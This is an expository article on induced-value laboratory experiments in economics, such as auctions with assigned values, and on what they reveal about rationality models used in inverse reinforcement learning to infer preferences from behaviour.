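# Induced-value experiments: testing models of human rationality when the reward is known

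## Why researchers pay people under a known reward scheme

An induced-value experiment is a laboratory study in which the experimenter decides what each outcome is worth to the participants by promising them money for it, or points that convert to money. For example, a buyer might get a card promising that the experimenter will redeem one unit of an unnamed good for $10. The buyer has no other reason to value the good, so it is worth $10 during the session, and the experimenter knows this because she set the amount. Economists call this an induced value. What a mug or a shorter commute is worth to someone is an own value, which economists also call "home-grown", and the experimenter has no record of it.

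Economists developed the method to test theories of markets, but it also bears on a problem they share with computer scientists, inferring what people want from what they do. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or step a number for how good it is, and searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL starts from the behaviour of a person, the demonstrator, and works back to a reward function that would explain it. The approach already has large commercial uses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model with 360 million parameters that uses 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that improved route quality by 16 to 24%. It is harder to say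 whether those travellers mind hills as much as the model implies, because nobody assigned them a known reward to compare the estimate with.

### Two unknowns and one record of behaviour

What a person does depends on what she wants and also on how she gets from wanting to doing, mistakes included. Any method that infers the wants has to assume something about the mistakes. That assumption is the rationality model, and the most common one is the Boltzmann model (economists call it logit choice). It makes the probability of an option grow exponentially with the option's value:

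P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

The number β measures how strongly a person's choices depend on the values of the options. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she picks the best option almost every time.

Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time. With two options, the formula reduces to P(A)/P(B) = exp(β × the difference in value), so β times the difference equals ln(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. Their choices reveal only that product. The difference could be $2 with a β of 0.5 per dollar, 20 cents with a β of 5, or $20 with a β of 0.05, which would mean they care a great deal but choose sloppily. Watching them make the same choice for another year would make the 73% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't separate β from the difference in value.

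If a person picks A over B 73% of the time and the researcher knows that A pays $2 more, then β is 0.5 per dollar under the Boltzmann model. The model then predicts that she will pick the higher-paying option about 88% of the time when the gap is $4, and about 95% of the time when it is $6. If she still picks it only 73% of the time at those gaps, the model is wrong about her.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the Boltzmann assumption, with its one free parameter, and ask what an observer can infer from behaviour without assuming anything about rationality. They describe a person as a pair, made up of a reward function R and a "planner" p that turns any reward function into behaviour. Their first theorem is that for every behaviour and every reward function, some planner links the two, so behaviour alone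 cannot rule out any reward function. The proof, which they call trivial, is to pick the planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.

Changing the sign of the reward gives a vivid example. Suppose someone can take either a $10 note or a $5 note, and the reward R scores the notes at 10 and 5. A person who perfectly maximises R takes the $10 note. Under −R the notes score −10 and −5, so a person who perfectly minimises −R also takes the $10 note. These two people would act identically in every possible situation, although the first wants money and is good at getting it, while the second hates money and is hopeless at avoiding it.

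More data cannot separate them, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows exactly how the person behaves. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguities IRL researchers usually worry about. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its rewards up to a constant. That proof assumes the rationality model is known, so it does not apply to the planner problem, where the model is unknown.

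A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they show that flipping both signs adds almost nothing to that length. They also show that some useless explanations are among the very shortest, such as "this person wants nothing and just does these things", or "this person wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she does". They conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than these, and support this with qualitative arguments about how messy human bias is. The whole analysis depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. The sign-flip result doesn't need the conjecture about human bias, and it is a serious problem by itself, because an assistant that gets the sign wrong will work for the opposite of what the person wants.

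They conclude that the observer has to bring in assumptions that observation cannot supply, which they call normative assumptions. A payment scheme brings in a very mild one, that the participant would rather have more money than less. If the experimenter pays according to R, this assumption rules out −R. The experimenter can also change R. A planner is a function from rewards to behaviour, and in the field we observe that function at only one reward, which we cannot identify. With new cards, the experimenter can observe it at as many known rewards as the budget allows. If new cards change what people do, that rules out the planner that does the same thing whatever the reward. It does not rule out the person who hates money and is hopeless at avoiding it, because she would respond to every new card just as someone who loves money does. Only the assumption that people like money, which most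 people will find easy to grant, rules her out.

### From a buyer's card to a theory

A buyer whose card lets her redeem a unit for $10 earns $3 if she buys it at $7. A seller whose card sets a cost of $4 also earns $3 if he sells at $7. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Incentives*, give the general version, in which a buyer may hold several units of declining value. If her redemption values are $10, $8 and $5 and the price is $7, she should buy two units, because she would lose $2 on the third. The values on her cards thus determine how many units she should buy at each price, which is her demand curve.

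The experimenter does not need to know how much a participant values money. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, gives the derivation. If R(q) is what the experimenter pays for q units and p is the price, the buyer maximises U[R(q) − pq], where U is her private utility for money. Setting the derivative to zero gives U′ × [R′(q) − p] = 0. As long as U′ is positive, it cancels, leaving R′(q) = p, so a rich participant and a poor one with the same reward schedule should buy the same quantity. Smith also argues that value of this kind is not artificial, since company shares and banknotes are likewise valuable because of what their holders can claim with them.

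The cancellation works for sure payments, but when payments depend on chance, the curvature of U matters again. Someone who dislikes risk may turn down a gamble with a higher average payoff, and a researcher who equates dollars with reward will count that as an error. A partial remedy is to pay in lottery tickets. Harrison (1994), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*, ran sessions in which each point was worth one chance in 4,000 of winning 40 Canadian dollars, so 850 points gave a 21.25% chance of the prize. Expected utility is linear in the probability of winning, so for anyone who maximises it, attitudes to money risk should stop mattering. Economists have disputed whether this method works in practice, including in sealed-bid auctions.

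The practice of assigning values on cards is older than induced-value theory. Bergstrom (2002), in *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science*, traces it to Edward Chamberlin's classroom at Harvard. Chamberlin gave students cards with values or costs, let them walk around the room making deals, and wrote each price on the blackboard. Because he had assigned the values, he knew where supply and demand crossed. In 39 of 46 sessions the students made more trades than competitive theory predicts, usually at a lower average price. Chamberlin concluded in 1948 that the theory could not explain the behavior of people who don't know the equilibrium in advance. Other authors cited his paper four times in the next fourteen years.

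Vernon Smith had sat through one of these sessions as a Harvard student, when his classmates generally thought it was silly. In 1955, while teaching at Purdue University, he decided that the experiment was a good idea but had the wrong trading rules. He had buyers and sellers call out bids and offers to the whole room, as on a stock exchange, and he reopened the market for several "days" with the same cards so that people could learn. Prices now settled close to the level the cards implied. Smith assumed this was an accident, but it kept happening when he tried again with another class and different cards.

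In both sets of experiments, people's values were written on cards, but behaviour differed between the two because the rules of exchange and the chance to learn were different. A rationality model that fits people in one institution may not fit them in another.

The experiments Smith published in 1962, like Chamberlin's, used imaginary profits. His next published experiment, in 1964, paid cash, and successful students earned about $35 in 2002 money. He worked out the reasoning behind the payments in seminars at Purdue between 1964 and 1967, published it in 1976 as *Experimental economics: Induced value theory*, and extended it in 1982 in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science*.

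### Smith's four conditions

In his 1982 paper, Smith listed the conditions under which an experimenter can claim to control what participants value. Cox and Sadiraj note that he credited three of them (saliency, dominance and privacy) to the economist Louis Wilde.

Nonsatiation is the assumption that people want more of whatever the experimenter pays in. As Smith put it in 1980, a person given a costless choice between two alternatives that differ only in how much money they yield will always take the larger sum. It follows, as Healy notes in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, that the action that maximises utility of money is the action that maximises money. The assumption rules out participants who already have as much of the reward as they want, as well as the money-hater in Armstrong and Mindermann's puzzle.

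Saliency requires that a participant's pay depend on what she does, through a rule she knows. A fee for turning up is not salient, because everybody gets it whatever they do. Imaginary profits are not salient either. A rule that the participant has misread also fails the requirement, and to an observer her misreading looks just like irrationality. Cox and Sadiraj point out that raising the stakes may not help someone who wrongly believes she understands the task. Practice might help, but until it does, she is acting on a different reward function from the one the experimenter set.

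Dominance requires that the money outweigh everything else the participant gains or loses by choosing one action over another, including boredom and the effort of thinking. Harrison writes this as an inequality. Let v₀ be the payoff from the action the theory predicts, v₁ the payoff from another action, and c the subjective cost of taking the predicted action instead of the other. Dominance holds if v₀ > v₁ + c. Suppose the best bid in a task earns $3.00 and a rough guess earns $2.97. A participant who would pay five cents to avoid the arithmetic is right to guess, and a researcher who scores her as irrational has mismeasured her reward. There is nearly always a range of actions near the best one that earn almost as much, and Harrison objects that in many well-known experiments virtually all of the supposed mistakes fall within it.

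Nobody can observe c. Harrison wants experimenters to report the range of costs for which their design would still satisfy the condition, and market experimenters commonly add a small commission (five cents a trade in Smith's early work) to compensate for the effort of trading. Smith admitted that the problem is never entirely solved, because payment fixes the gross value of an outcome but leaves its net value indeterminate when the costs of deciding and calculating cannot be observed. The reward in these experiments is therefore known only up to an error term, which good design makes small.

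Harrison's best example of real payments changing behaviour involves the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which people tend to contradict expected utility theory. In the first choice, they can have $5 for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of $25, an 89% chance of $5 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they can have an 11% chance of $5 or a 10% chance of $25. In both, taking the riskier option means giving up an 11% chance of $5 for a 10% chance of $25, so the theory requires people to pick the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. The economist John Conlisk gave 236 students a version with imaginary prizes of millions of dollars, and about half of them violated the theory. When he used real prizes of $5 and $25, 3 of 53 students did.

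Harrison acknowledges two weaknesses in this apparently strong evidence for paying people. Each paid student faced only one of the two choices, so the count of violations depends on combining answers from different people. They had also nearly vanished in a practice round with small imaginary sums, so perhaps the word "million" caused the violations. In Harrison's own sessions, with 20 students in each condition, 7 broke the rule when the prizes were imaginary, 3 when they were real and 1 when he paid in lottery tickets. These results also favor paying people, but the numbers are very small, and the drop from 3 to 1 could easily be chance.

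Reviews covering many tasks give weaker support for paying participants. Cox and Sadiraj report a 1999 survey by Camerer and Hogarth of 74 studies, in which payment improved average performance in 22, made no difference in 28 and made it worse in 9. *Experimental methods revisiting* explains that small payments can reduce people's own interest in a task, and large ones can make them perform worse under pressure. So a researcher who pays well has better grounds for claiming to know the reward, but can't be sure that participants will act as rationally as they can.

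Privacy, the last condition, requires that participants know only their own payoffs. Participants who cannot see what others earn have little reason to act on generosity, envy or the urge to come first. Cox and Sadiraj describe a market designed as a hard test of this condition. Every buyer has the same value and every seller the same lower cost, but there are more units on one side, so in equilibrium the scarce side takes all the gains. When values and costs are private and traders earn a small commission, the market is still highly efficient. When everyone can see everyone's values and costs, prices do not converge easily, apparently because people object to the split. However, many theories of strategic behaviour assume that players know one another's payoffs, and an experimenter who hides the payoffs cannot test those theories.

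Smith also claimed that what holds in the laboratory holds outside it under similar circumstances. An experiment can meet all four conditions without showing whether this is true.

### The forward test and the inverse test

When the reward is known, a researcher can test a rationality model in two directions. In the forward test, she gives the model the reward and compares its predictions with what people did. In the inverse test, she gives it only the behaviour and compares the reward it infers with the one people were paid under. IRL depends on the inverse direction. A good result in the forward test is encouraging, but the model may still do badly in the inverse test, for at least three reasons.

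The simplest reason is that a small error in predicting people's choices can produce a large error in inferring what they value, especially when their choices are consistent. For example, most people would call a Boltzmann model an excellent fit if its predictions were off by only one percentage point. With β at 0.5 per dollar, if a person chooses A 51% of the time rather than 50%, the inferred difference in value between the options changes by 8 cents. If she chooses A 99% of the time rather than 98%, it rises from $7.78 to $9.19. If she chooses A every time, the estimate is infinite.

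In a forward test, the researcher can fit β to the choices because she knows the values. In an inverse test, she has to get β from somewhere else, perhaps from another group of people or another task. If she uses a β of 0.5 and the demonstrator's β is actually 0.25, every dollar difference she infers between options will be half its true size, though her ranking of the options will still be correct.

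The third way arises when choices come in sequence. Suppose a person at a fork can go right, which pays $1 at once, or left, which pays nothing but leads to a room with $3 in it. She goes left. An observer could conclude that she wants the money in the room, or that she values going left itself at $3 and has no interest in the room. If she does not discount the future, both accounts predict the same behaviour at this fork, including how often she makes mistakes. But if the room were closed off, the first account predicts that she would go right for the dollar, while the second predicts that she would still go left.

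Rawat and Rust give the extreme version, in which each action's reward equals the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward fits any behaviour perfectly, and the behaviour is even optimal for it under the softmax model (the Boltzmann formula applied to choices with consequences). But it is the wrong reward, because it counts the value of everything that happens later as part of the reward for the action that leads there. No goodness-of-fit statistic would expose this mistake if people were acting on their own values, but a researcher who knows the true reward can check the inferred one against it.

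A model can also be wrong about how someone chooses and still rank her options correctly. The Boltzmann model predicts that people pick the better option more reliably as the stakes rise, so someone who picks it 90% of the time regardless of the stakes violates the model. An analyst who applied the model to her choices would still put every pair of options in the right order. That is enough if the analyst needs only the order, but not if the analyst needs to know how much better one option is than another.

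### The same formula in two fields

All this would be of limited interest to computer scientists if economists had been testing some model of their own. Rawat and Rust show that they have not. Their survey sets IRL beside dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions, and finds the two fields using the same equation:

P(a in state s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

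Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including the immediate reward and discounted future rewards, and the sum runs over all available actions. The factor 1/σ plays the role of β. For a single choice with no consequences beyond the payoff, Q is the payoff and the equation reduces to the Boltzmann formula.

Econometricians and IRL researchers explain the randomness in choices differently. Econometricians assume that the person makes no mistakes. Each option carries a small extra payoff from a passing whim, which she feels but the observer cannot see, and she always takes the option with the highest total payoff. If these extra payoffs follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution with scale σ, her choices look to the observer exactly like the equation. IRL researchers assume instead that there are no whims and that the agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable, equal to σ times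 the entropy of its choices. Rawat and Rust, who write from the economists' side, find it unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own behaviour.

Choice frequencies cannot distinguish the two accounts, which is convenient for testing because if paid participants fail to follow the equation, the failure counts against both. The accounts differ over what a deviation means. A whim is part of what the person wants, so an analyst who respects her preferences should respect it, but a slip is not part of what she wants. Induced values help a little in telling the two apart, since it is hard to have whims about a nameless good that exists only as a number on a card. When a buyer with a $10 card turns down a unit at $7, a slip or a reluctance to bother is a more likely explanation than a whim.

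A one-off choice between two payments tests only the exponential link between value and choice. Inverse reinforcement learning from drivers or people teaching robots also makes assumptions about how far ahead people look and what they believe their actions will lead to. A model can be right about the link but wrong about those other assumptions.

A known reward can also help researchers infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. The researchers assume the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and use the serves to infer what each player believes about his chances with each direction. No experimenter set this reward, so the inference depends on the players wanting to win the game. If a player was sparing a sore shoulder for the next set, he would have a different reward, and the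 researchers would mistake his caution for a wrong belief about his chances.

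## Sealed-bid auctions: recovering values the experimenter assigned

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. The US Forest Service has sold timber this way. An economist studying such a sale can see the bids, but she wants to know each bidder's value, the most that bidder would have been willing to pay, because the best rules for the next sale depend on these values. This is a fairly simple case of the inverse problem, since each person makes one choice and the payoffs are clear.

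Economists usually infer bidders' values from their bids by assuming that everyone bids optimally. Many of their colleagues find this implausible, because the optimal bid is the solution to a complicated differential equation. In *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, Bajari and Hortaçsu (2003) tested the assumption on bids from a laboratory auction. They estimated the values from the bids alone under four rationality models, then compared the estimates with the values the experimenters had assigned.

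The bids came from an experiment that Dyer, Kagel and Levin published in 1989. Eighteen MBA students at the University of Houston took part, in three sessions of six. In each auction, every student received a value between $0 and $30, with all amounts equally likely, and the winner earned her value minus her bid. Students wrote down one bid for a market with three bidders and another for a market with six, and a coin toss decided which market was used. They also wrote a third bid for when they did not know the number of rivals, which Bajari and Hortaçsu left out. After each auction, the experimenters put all the bids and values on a blackboard. Researchers can therefore compare what the same person bid, with the same value, against two rivals and against five.

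### From a bid back to a value

A bidder who bids her full value gains nothing by winning, so she should bid less. How much less depends on the competition. Let v be her value, b her bid, N the number of bidders and G(b) the share of all bids that fall below b. If her rivals bid independently, she beats all N − 1 of them with probability G(b)^(N−1), and her expected profit is

(v − b) × G(b)^(N−1)

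Suppose she thinks about adding one cent to her bid. She will pay an extra cent in every case where she would have won anyway. In return, she will gain v − b in the rare cases where the extra cent carries her past the highest rival. At the best bid, the cost and the gain are equal. Setting the derivative of expected profit to zero and rearranging gives the formula for recovering her value:

v = b + G(b) / (g(b) × (N − 1))

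The new term, g(b), is the density of bids at b, or how thickly bids cluster around that amount. The fraction is the amount she holds back. If few people bid near b, then g(b) is small, an extra cent rarely changes who wins, and she holds back a lot. If she has many rivals, N − 1 is large and she holds back little. With enough bids, an economist can estimate everything on the right-hand side and calculate v without asking bidders what the item is worth to them.

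With three bidders and values spread evenly from $0 to $30, the theory predicts that people bid two-thirds of their value. Bids are then spread evenly from $0 to $20, so G(b) = b/20 and g(b) = 1/20. Since G(b)/g(b) = b, the formula becomes v = b + b/2 = 1.5b. A bid of $16 gives a value of $24, which is correct if the bidder follows the theory.

The Houston students bid more than that. With three bidders, they bid about 0.81 of their values on average, so a student with a $24 value bid around $19.44. Their bids were still spread fairly evenly, now up to about $24.30, so G(b)/g(b) is again b. The formula still gives 1.5b, which is $29.16 for this student, or about 1.22 times her true value.

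The economist could not detect the mistake from the bids alone. Students who overbid for values of up to $30 produce the same bids as perfectly rational students with values of up to about $36. The formula can convert any well-behaved set of bids into values that make those bids optimal, so such bids cannot refute the assumption of optimal bidding. This is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's result about behaviour and planners.

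With six bidders, the theory predicts bids of five-sixths of value, so the formula becomes v = 1.2b. The students bid about 0.87 of value, so the formula overstates their values by about 4%. The error is smaller than with three bidders partly because the formula multiplies bids by 1.2 instead of 1.5. If everyone bid their full value, it would overstate values by 20% with six bidders and by 50% with three.

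### How close the estimates came

Bajari and Hortaçsu compared the estimated values with the true ones using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap, at any dollar amount, between the share of true values below that amount and the share of estimated values below it. For the model just described, which they call symmetric risk-neutral, the distance was 0.18 with three bidders, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two distributions were the same. The arithmetic above accounts for almost all of this gap, because if the estimates run up to about $36, only 82% of them are below $30, while all the true values are. With six bidders the distance was 0.05, and the test did not reject the hypothesis.

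These figures can be compared with a much cruder method, which treats each bid as the bidder's value. If students bid exactly 0.81 of value with three bidders, the crude method would underestimate values by 0.19. The theory of optimal bidding did about as badly, but it overestimated them. With six bidders, the crude method would be off by about 0.13, so the theory helped in that case.

The other models each relax part of this one. The asymmetric model lets bidders draw values from different distributions. The risk-averse model lets them accept a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. In the learning model, they respond to the bids they have seen on the blackboard, and in the logit model they make random errors. For each model, the table gives the largest and average gaps that Bajari and Hortaçsu reported between the true and estimated distributions.

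| Model | Largest gap, 3 bidders | Largest gap, 6 bidders | Average gap, 3 bidders | Average gap, 6 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, risk-neutral | 0.18 (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Asymmetric, risk-neutral | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Risk-averse, coefficient set at 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Learning | 0.25 (rejected) | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Logit | not computed | not computed | 0.12 | 0.10 |

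The tests ignore sampling error in the estimated values, so their results are approximate. The working paper also gives two figures for the asymmetric model with three bidders, 0.038 and 0.054, though the test does not reject with either.

The learning model did badly with three bidders even though the students really could see past bids. It has to estimate what each student expected from whatever was on the blackboard at the time, which in the early auctions was very little, and the students' bids did not follow the blackboard as closely as the model requires. (Bidders who never settle down need a different method.)

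### A success that may be an accident

Bajari and Hortaçsu favoured the asymmetric model in 2003. This is surprising because the experimenters drew everyone's values from the same distribution, so the assumption that distinguishes this model is false. They say they discovered the improvement "quite by accident" and have no deep explanation for it, but suggest that some students got a thrill from winning. The most aggressive bidder, bidder 12, bid about 90% of his value in auctions with three bidders, and the model estimated his values at 1.23 times the assigned ones. If he enjoyed winning, the assigned value would be only part of his reward, and the model's higher estimate might be right. In Smith's terms, the payment would have failed the dominance condition.

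There is a reason to doubt that allowing for differences between bidders explains the improvement. The asymmetric formula gives each rival j a separate distribution of bids:

v = b + 1 / Σ (g_j(b)/G_j(b))

Suppose each rival bids some fixed fraction of a value that is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $30. Then g_j(b)/G_j(b) equals 1/b for any fraction, as long as b is below that rival's highest possible bid. With two rivals, the sum is 2/b, so the formula again returns 1.5b and should overstate values about as much as the symmetric one does. But the regressions in the working paper imply that the estimated values were typically about 1.2 times the bids in both market sizes, which is the correct multiple for five rivals.

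The calculation may have counted all five other students in each six-person session as rivals, even in markets of three. This is a guess, because Bajari and Hortaçsu don't state which rivals they summed over. It would also explain why the risk-averse model did not do better with three bidders. With a coefficient of 0.5, that model halves the amount a bidder holds back, giving v = 1.25b with two rivals. For students who bid 0.81 of value, the estimate would be 1.01 times the true value, yet the reported gap was 0.09. With five rivals the multiple would be 1.1, which understates values by about 11% and produces a gap close to the one reported.

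In the abstract of the published version, Bajari and Hortaçsu (2005) credit the risk-averse model with reasonable estimates and no longer single out the asymmetric model. The 2003 result for the asymmetric model therefore gives only limited support for inferring values from behaviour.

### Can bids reveal how people feel about risk?

Overbidding is one of the most reliable findings in experiments on first-price auctions. Cox, Smith and Walker argued in the 1980s that risk aversion explains it, since a higher bid works like insurance against losing. In their model, a profit of x dollars gives utility x^θ. A risk-neutral bidder has θ = 1, a risk-averse one has a lower θ, and 1 − θ is her coefficient of risk aversion. The recovery formula changes only slightly:

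v = b + θ × (the amount a risk-neutral bidder would hold back)

A coefficient of 0.5, typical of earlier experiments, predicts bids of 0.80 of value with three bidders and 0.91 with six. The students bid about 0.81 and 0.87, so the model fits the three-bidder market very well but predicts too much overbidding in the six-bidder one.

The individual results show the same problem. Using the assigned values, Bajari and Hortaçsu estimated each student's coefficient twice, once from the bids for three-bidder markets and once from the bids for six-bidder markets. One student's coefficient was 0.51 with three bidders and 0.04 with six. It is odd for a person's attitude to risk to depend so much on how many rivals she has, especially when she wrote both bids only minutes apart. Bajari and Hortaçsu acknowledge that a more complicated utility function might explain the difference.

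The tests so far are forward tests. For the inverse test, the economist must also estimate θ from the bids. Bajari and Hortaçsu tried Sandra Campo's method, which assumes that all bidders draw their values from the same distribution. If they do, one student's 70th-percentile bid should come from the same value as another's, and the difference between the two bids should reflect the students' attitudes to risk.

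This did not work. The estimated coefficients for three-bidder markets ranged from 0.40 to 1.15 in the first session and from 0.80 to 3.69 in the third. A coefficient above 1 makes θ negative, so the formula gives the student a value lower than her bid. The estimates also changed a lot when Bajari and Hortaçsu added or removed a few observations. After many attempts to fix the method, they set the coefficient at 0.5 for everyone.

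Researchers had arrived at 0.5 by comparing bids with assigned values in earlier auction experiments. So the risk-averse model's estimates of hidden values relied on a number from experiments where researchers knew the values. That may be sensible, but an economist who uses 0.5 to study timber sales has to assume that timber companies bidding for large contracts are as risk-averse as students bidding for a few dollars.

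Better data can reduce this dependence. Chernomaz and Yoshimoto (2014), in *Are Estimates of Asymmetric First-Price Auction Models Credible?*, used an experiment with 63 undergraduates at Ohio State University. In each round, students first bid in three-person auctions, each with a value of up to $18.75. Two of the three then became partners, took the higher of their two values as their joint value, and bid against the third. The third student and the partner with the higher value therefore bid twice with the same value but against different competition, and the differences between their two bids provide information about their attitudes to risk.

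In Chernomaz and Yoshimoto's experiment, bidders did differ, since partners tended to have higher values than people bidding alone. Assuming risk neutrality still inflated the estimated values, as it had with the Houston students. Allowing for risk aversion made the estimates considerably more accurate, and for their more flexible models they could not reject equality between the true and estimated distributions. They used only the second half of the rounds, because the students were still visibly learning in the first half.

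### Perhaps the mistakes were too cheap to matter

Harrison's 1989 complaint about first-price auction experiments was that subjects lose little money by bidding wrongly. A student with a value of $24 and two rivals who follow the theory does best to bid $16, which wins 64% of the time and earns $8 when it does, for an expected profit of $5.12. If she bids $20, she always wins but earns only $4, so overbidding by a quarter costs her about $1. A student with a value of $3 can make any bid below $3 and lose practically nothing compared with her best bid. Bajari and Hortaçsu calculate that departures from the theory cost students an average of 36 cents per auction with three bidders and 5 cents with six.

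Even if Harrison is right, the economist's estimates would still be wrong. The formula treats each bid as exactly optimal, so a mistake that loses the bidder little money can cause a large error in the estimate of her value. For the student who gave up $1 by bidding $20, the formula would overstate her value by $6.

Bajari and Hortaçsu reply that the low cost of mistakes does not explain their pattern. Overbidding costs more with six bidders than with three, and underbidding costs less, so if cost were the explanation, students should have overbid less and underbid more. They agree that overbidding shrank, but they do not find the matching change in underbidding. A later count of the same bids supports Harrison more. Grundl and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Inference in First-Price Auctions*, find that 91.3% of bids were above the theoretical level with three bidders and 74.4% with six, so the share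 at or below it rose from about 9% to 26%. But they point out that with six bidders the theoretical bid is already close to the full value, which leaves less room for overbidding whatever the cause.

The direction of the mistakes with three bidders is harder for Harrison to explain. Our student with the $24 value loses about $1.12 by bidding $4 too much and only 80 cents by bidding $4 too little. If students simply hadn't bothered to be precise, they should have underbid at least as often as they overbid, but more than nine in ten bids were too high. Low stakes can explain why students tolerated their mistakes, but some other motive or belief must have made them bid too high.

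### Why the logit model did so badly

The logit equilibrium model makes Harrison's idea precise by assuming that people make a mistake more often the less it costs them. It is the Boltzmann model with expected profit as the value of each bid and λ in place of β. It also assumes that bidders have correct expectations about how their equally error-prone rivals will bid.

To estimate it, Bajari and Hortaçsu assumed that values lay between two unknown endpoints and looked for the endpoints and the λ that made the observed bids most likely. The true endpoints were $0 and $30. The estimates were $2.31 and $38.12 with three bidders, and $8.44 and $31.21 with six. By average gap, the model was the worst of the five with six bidders and the second worst, ahead of only the learning model, with three.

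The trouble comes from people with low values. Suppose a student has a value of $12 and faces five rivals who follow the theory. Her best bid is $10, but it wins only about 1% of the time, so its expected profit is 2 cents, compared with nothing for a bid of zero. With λ at about 5 per dollar, roughly the estimate for six bidders, the model predicts that she is only about 10% more likely to bid $10 than zero. It also predicts that a student with a value of $1 will bid $8 nearly as often as 50 cents, because a bid of $8 wins so rarely that its expected loss is only 2 cents.

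Even when real students had almost no chance of winning, they bid a little below their values, and none of the 828 bids was above the bidder's value. A low bid was therefore good evidence of a low value. An analyst using the logit model cannot use this evidence, because the model treats low bids as mostly noise that could have come from people with many different values.

Bajari and Hortaçsu point out that letting people concentrate harder when more is at stake would make the model worse. Less is at stake with six bidders than with three, so the revised model would predict bigger errors with six. But the students' bids departed from the theory by an average of $0.94 with six bidders and $2.55 with three.

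Related models have done much better at explaining bids from known values. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey showed in 2002 that a logit model with risk-averse bidders explains overbidding well. They gave the model the assigned values and used the bids to estimate only λ and the risk coefficient. When Bajari and Hortaçsu tried the same combination on the Houston bids without the values, the fit was extremely poor. When the values are hidden, an analyst has to decide whether a high bid came from a high value, risk aversion or random error, and many mixtures of the three fit about equally well. With only one market size, no set of bids could rule out that bidders make no errors, so Bajari and Hortaçsu needed data from two sizes.

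This is evidence against using the Boltzmann model with a single λ when expected profits are sometimes large and sometimes close to zero. It should worry IRL researchers whose tasks have that feature, for instance if a demonstrator makes many small choices that hardly affect her total reward. The model will treat careful behaviour in those choices as noise.

### Settling for a range

Economists have proposed many other explanations for overbidding since the 1980s, including regret at losing and uncertainty about the odds, but have not agreed on one. Grundl and Zhu suggest a method that doesn't require an explanation. They assume only that nobody bids more than her value, and that nobody bids less than a risk-neutral person would with the same value and rivals. The first assumption makes the bid a lower bound on the value. The second makes the standard formula's answer an upper bound, so an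 economist who has already used the formula can keep her calculations and reinterpret the result.

With three bidders, a bid of $16 then implies a value between $16 and $24. The economist can narrow this range by combining markets with different numbers of bidders. The median student value was about $15. If students bid 0.81 of their value with three bidders, the median bid is about $12.15, which implies a median value between $12.15 and $18.23. If they bid 0.87 with six bidders, the median bid is $13.05, which implies a median value between $13.05 and $15.66. The values are the same in both markets, so the true median must lie in both ranges. Here the six-bidder range lies entirely within the three-bidder range, so it sets both bounds.

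Grundl and Zhu checked their bounds on the Houston data and found that the true values lay inside them, even though more than a quarter of the six-bidder bids broke the second assumption. Most of the bids below the theoretical level came from students with low values, and these violations did not push the bounds past the true values. The check is not very demanding, however, since Grundl and Zhu chose the assumption because laboratory bidders usually overbid. Some evidence, for example from takeover contests, suggests that companies in real auctions also overbid, but detecting overbidding outside the laboratory requires further assumptions about values.

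A range is sometimes enough to make a decision, such as where to set a reserve price, the minimum a seller will accept. For the three-bidder market, the bounds give the seller little guidance because the best reserve price could be anything from $0 to $16.60. For the six-bidder market, they rule out every reserve price above zero, so the seller can choose zero without knowing why people overbid.

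### Choices that affect later choices

Salz and Vespa (2020), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, ran a similar test on a game in which, unlike in these auctions, choices in one period affect the options in the next. Two participants each control a firm, which is either in a market or out of it. When both firms are in, each participant chooses high or low output. They earn more if both choose low, but each can gain by switching to high. Each participant then decides whether their firm will be in the market next period. A firm that leaves receives a random payment, and a firm that returns pays a partly random fee. Participants see only their own random amounts.

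The analyst observes only who is in the market and when. From this she must recover three numbers that Salz and Vespa set: how much a firm gains from its own output, how much it loses from its rival's, and the fixed part of the entry fee. Her rationality model is a Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which each firm does the best it can given the other's strategy and considers only the present situation, not past behavior. Two firms that keep output low by threatening to punish each other violate this model, because punishment requires them to remember who cheated.

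Salz and Vespa gave participants an incentive to collude. In one version of the game, firms could earn about 450% more by keeping output low than they would in the Markov-perfect equilibrium. Unlike Bajari and Hortaçsu, they also used the rewards estimated from one version to predict what people would do in another version with different payoffs, and then had participants play that version. To separate the effect of collusion from other errors, they ran extra sessions in which firms could not choose their output.

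The model ignored collusion, although many participants tried to collude at the start. This omission caused only modest prediction errors in most cases, because cooperation usually broke down within a few periods and participants then behaved much as the equilibrium predicts. If they had been able to talk to each other, they might have colluded for longer and the errors might have been larger.

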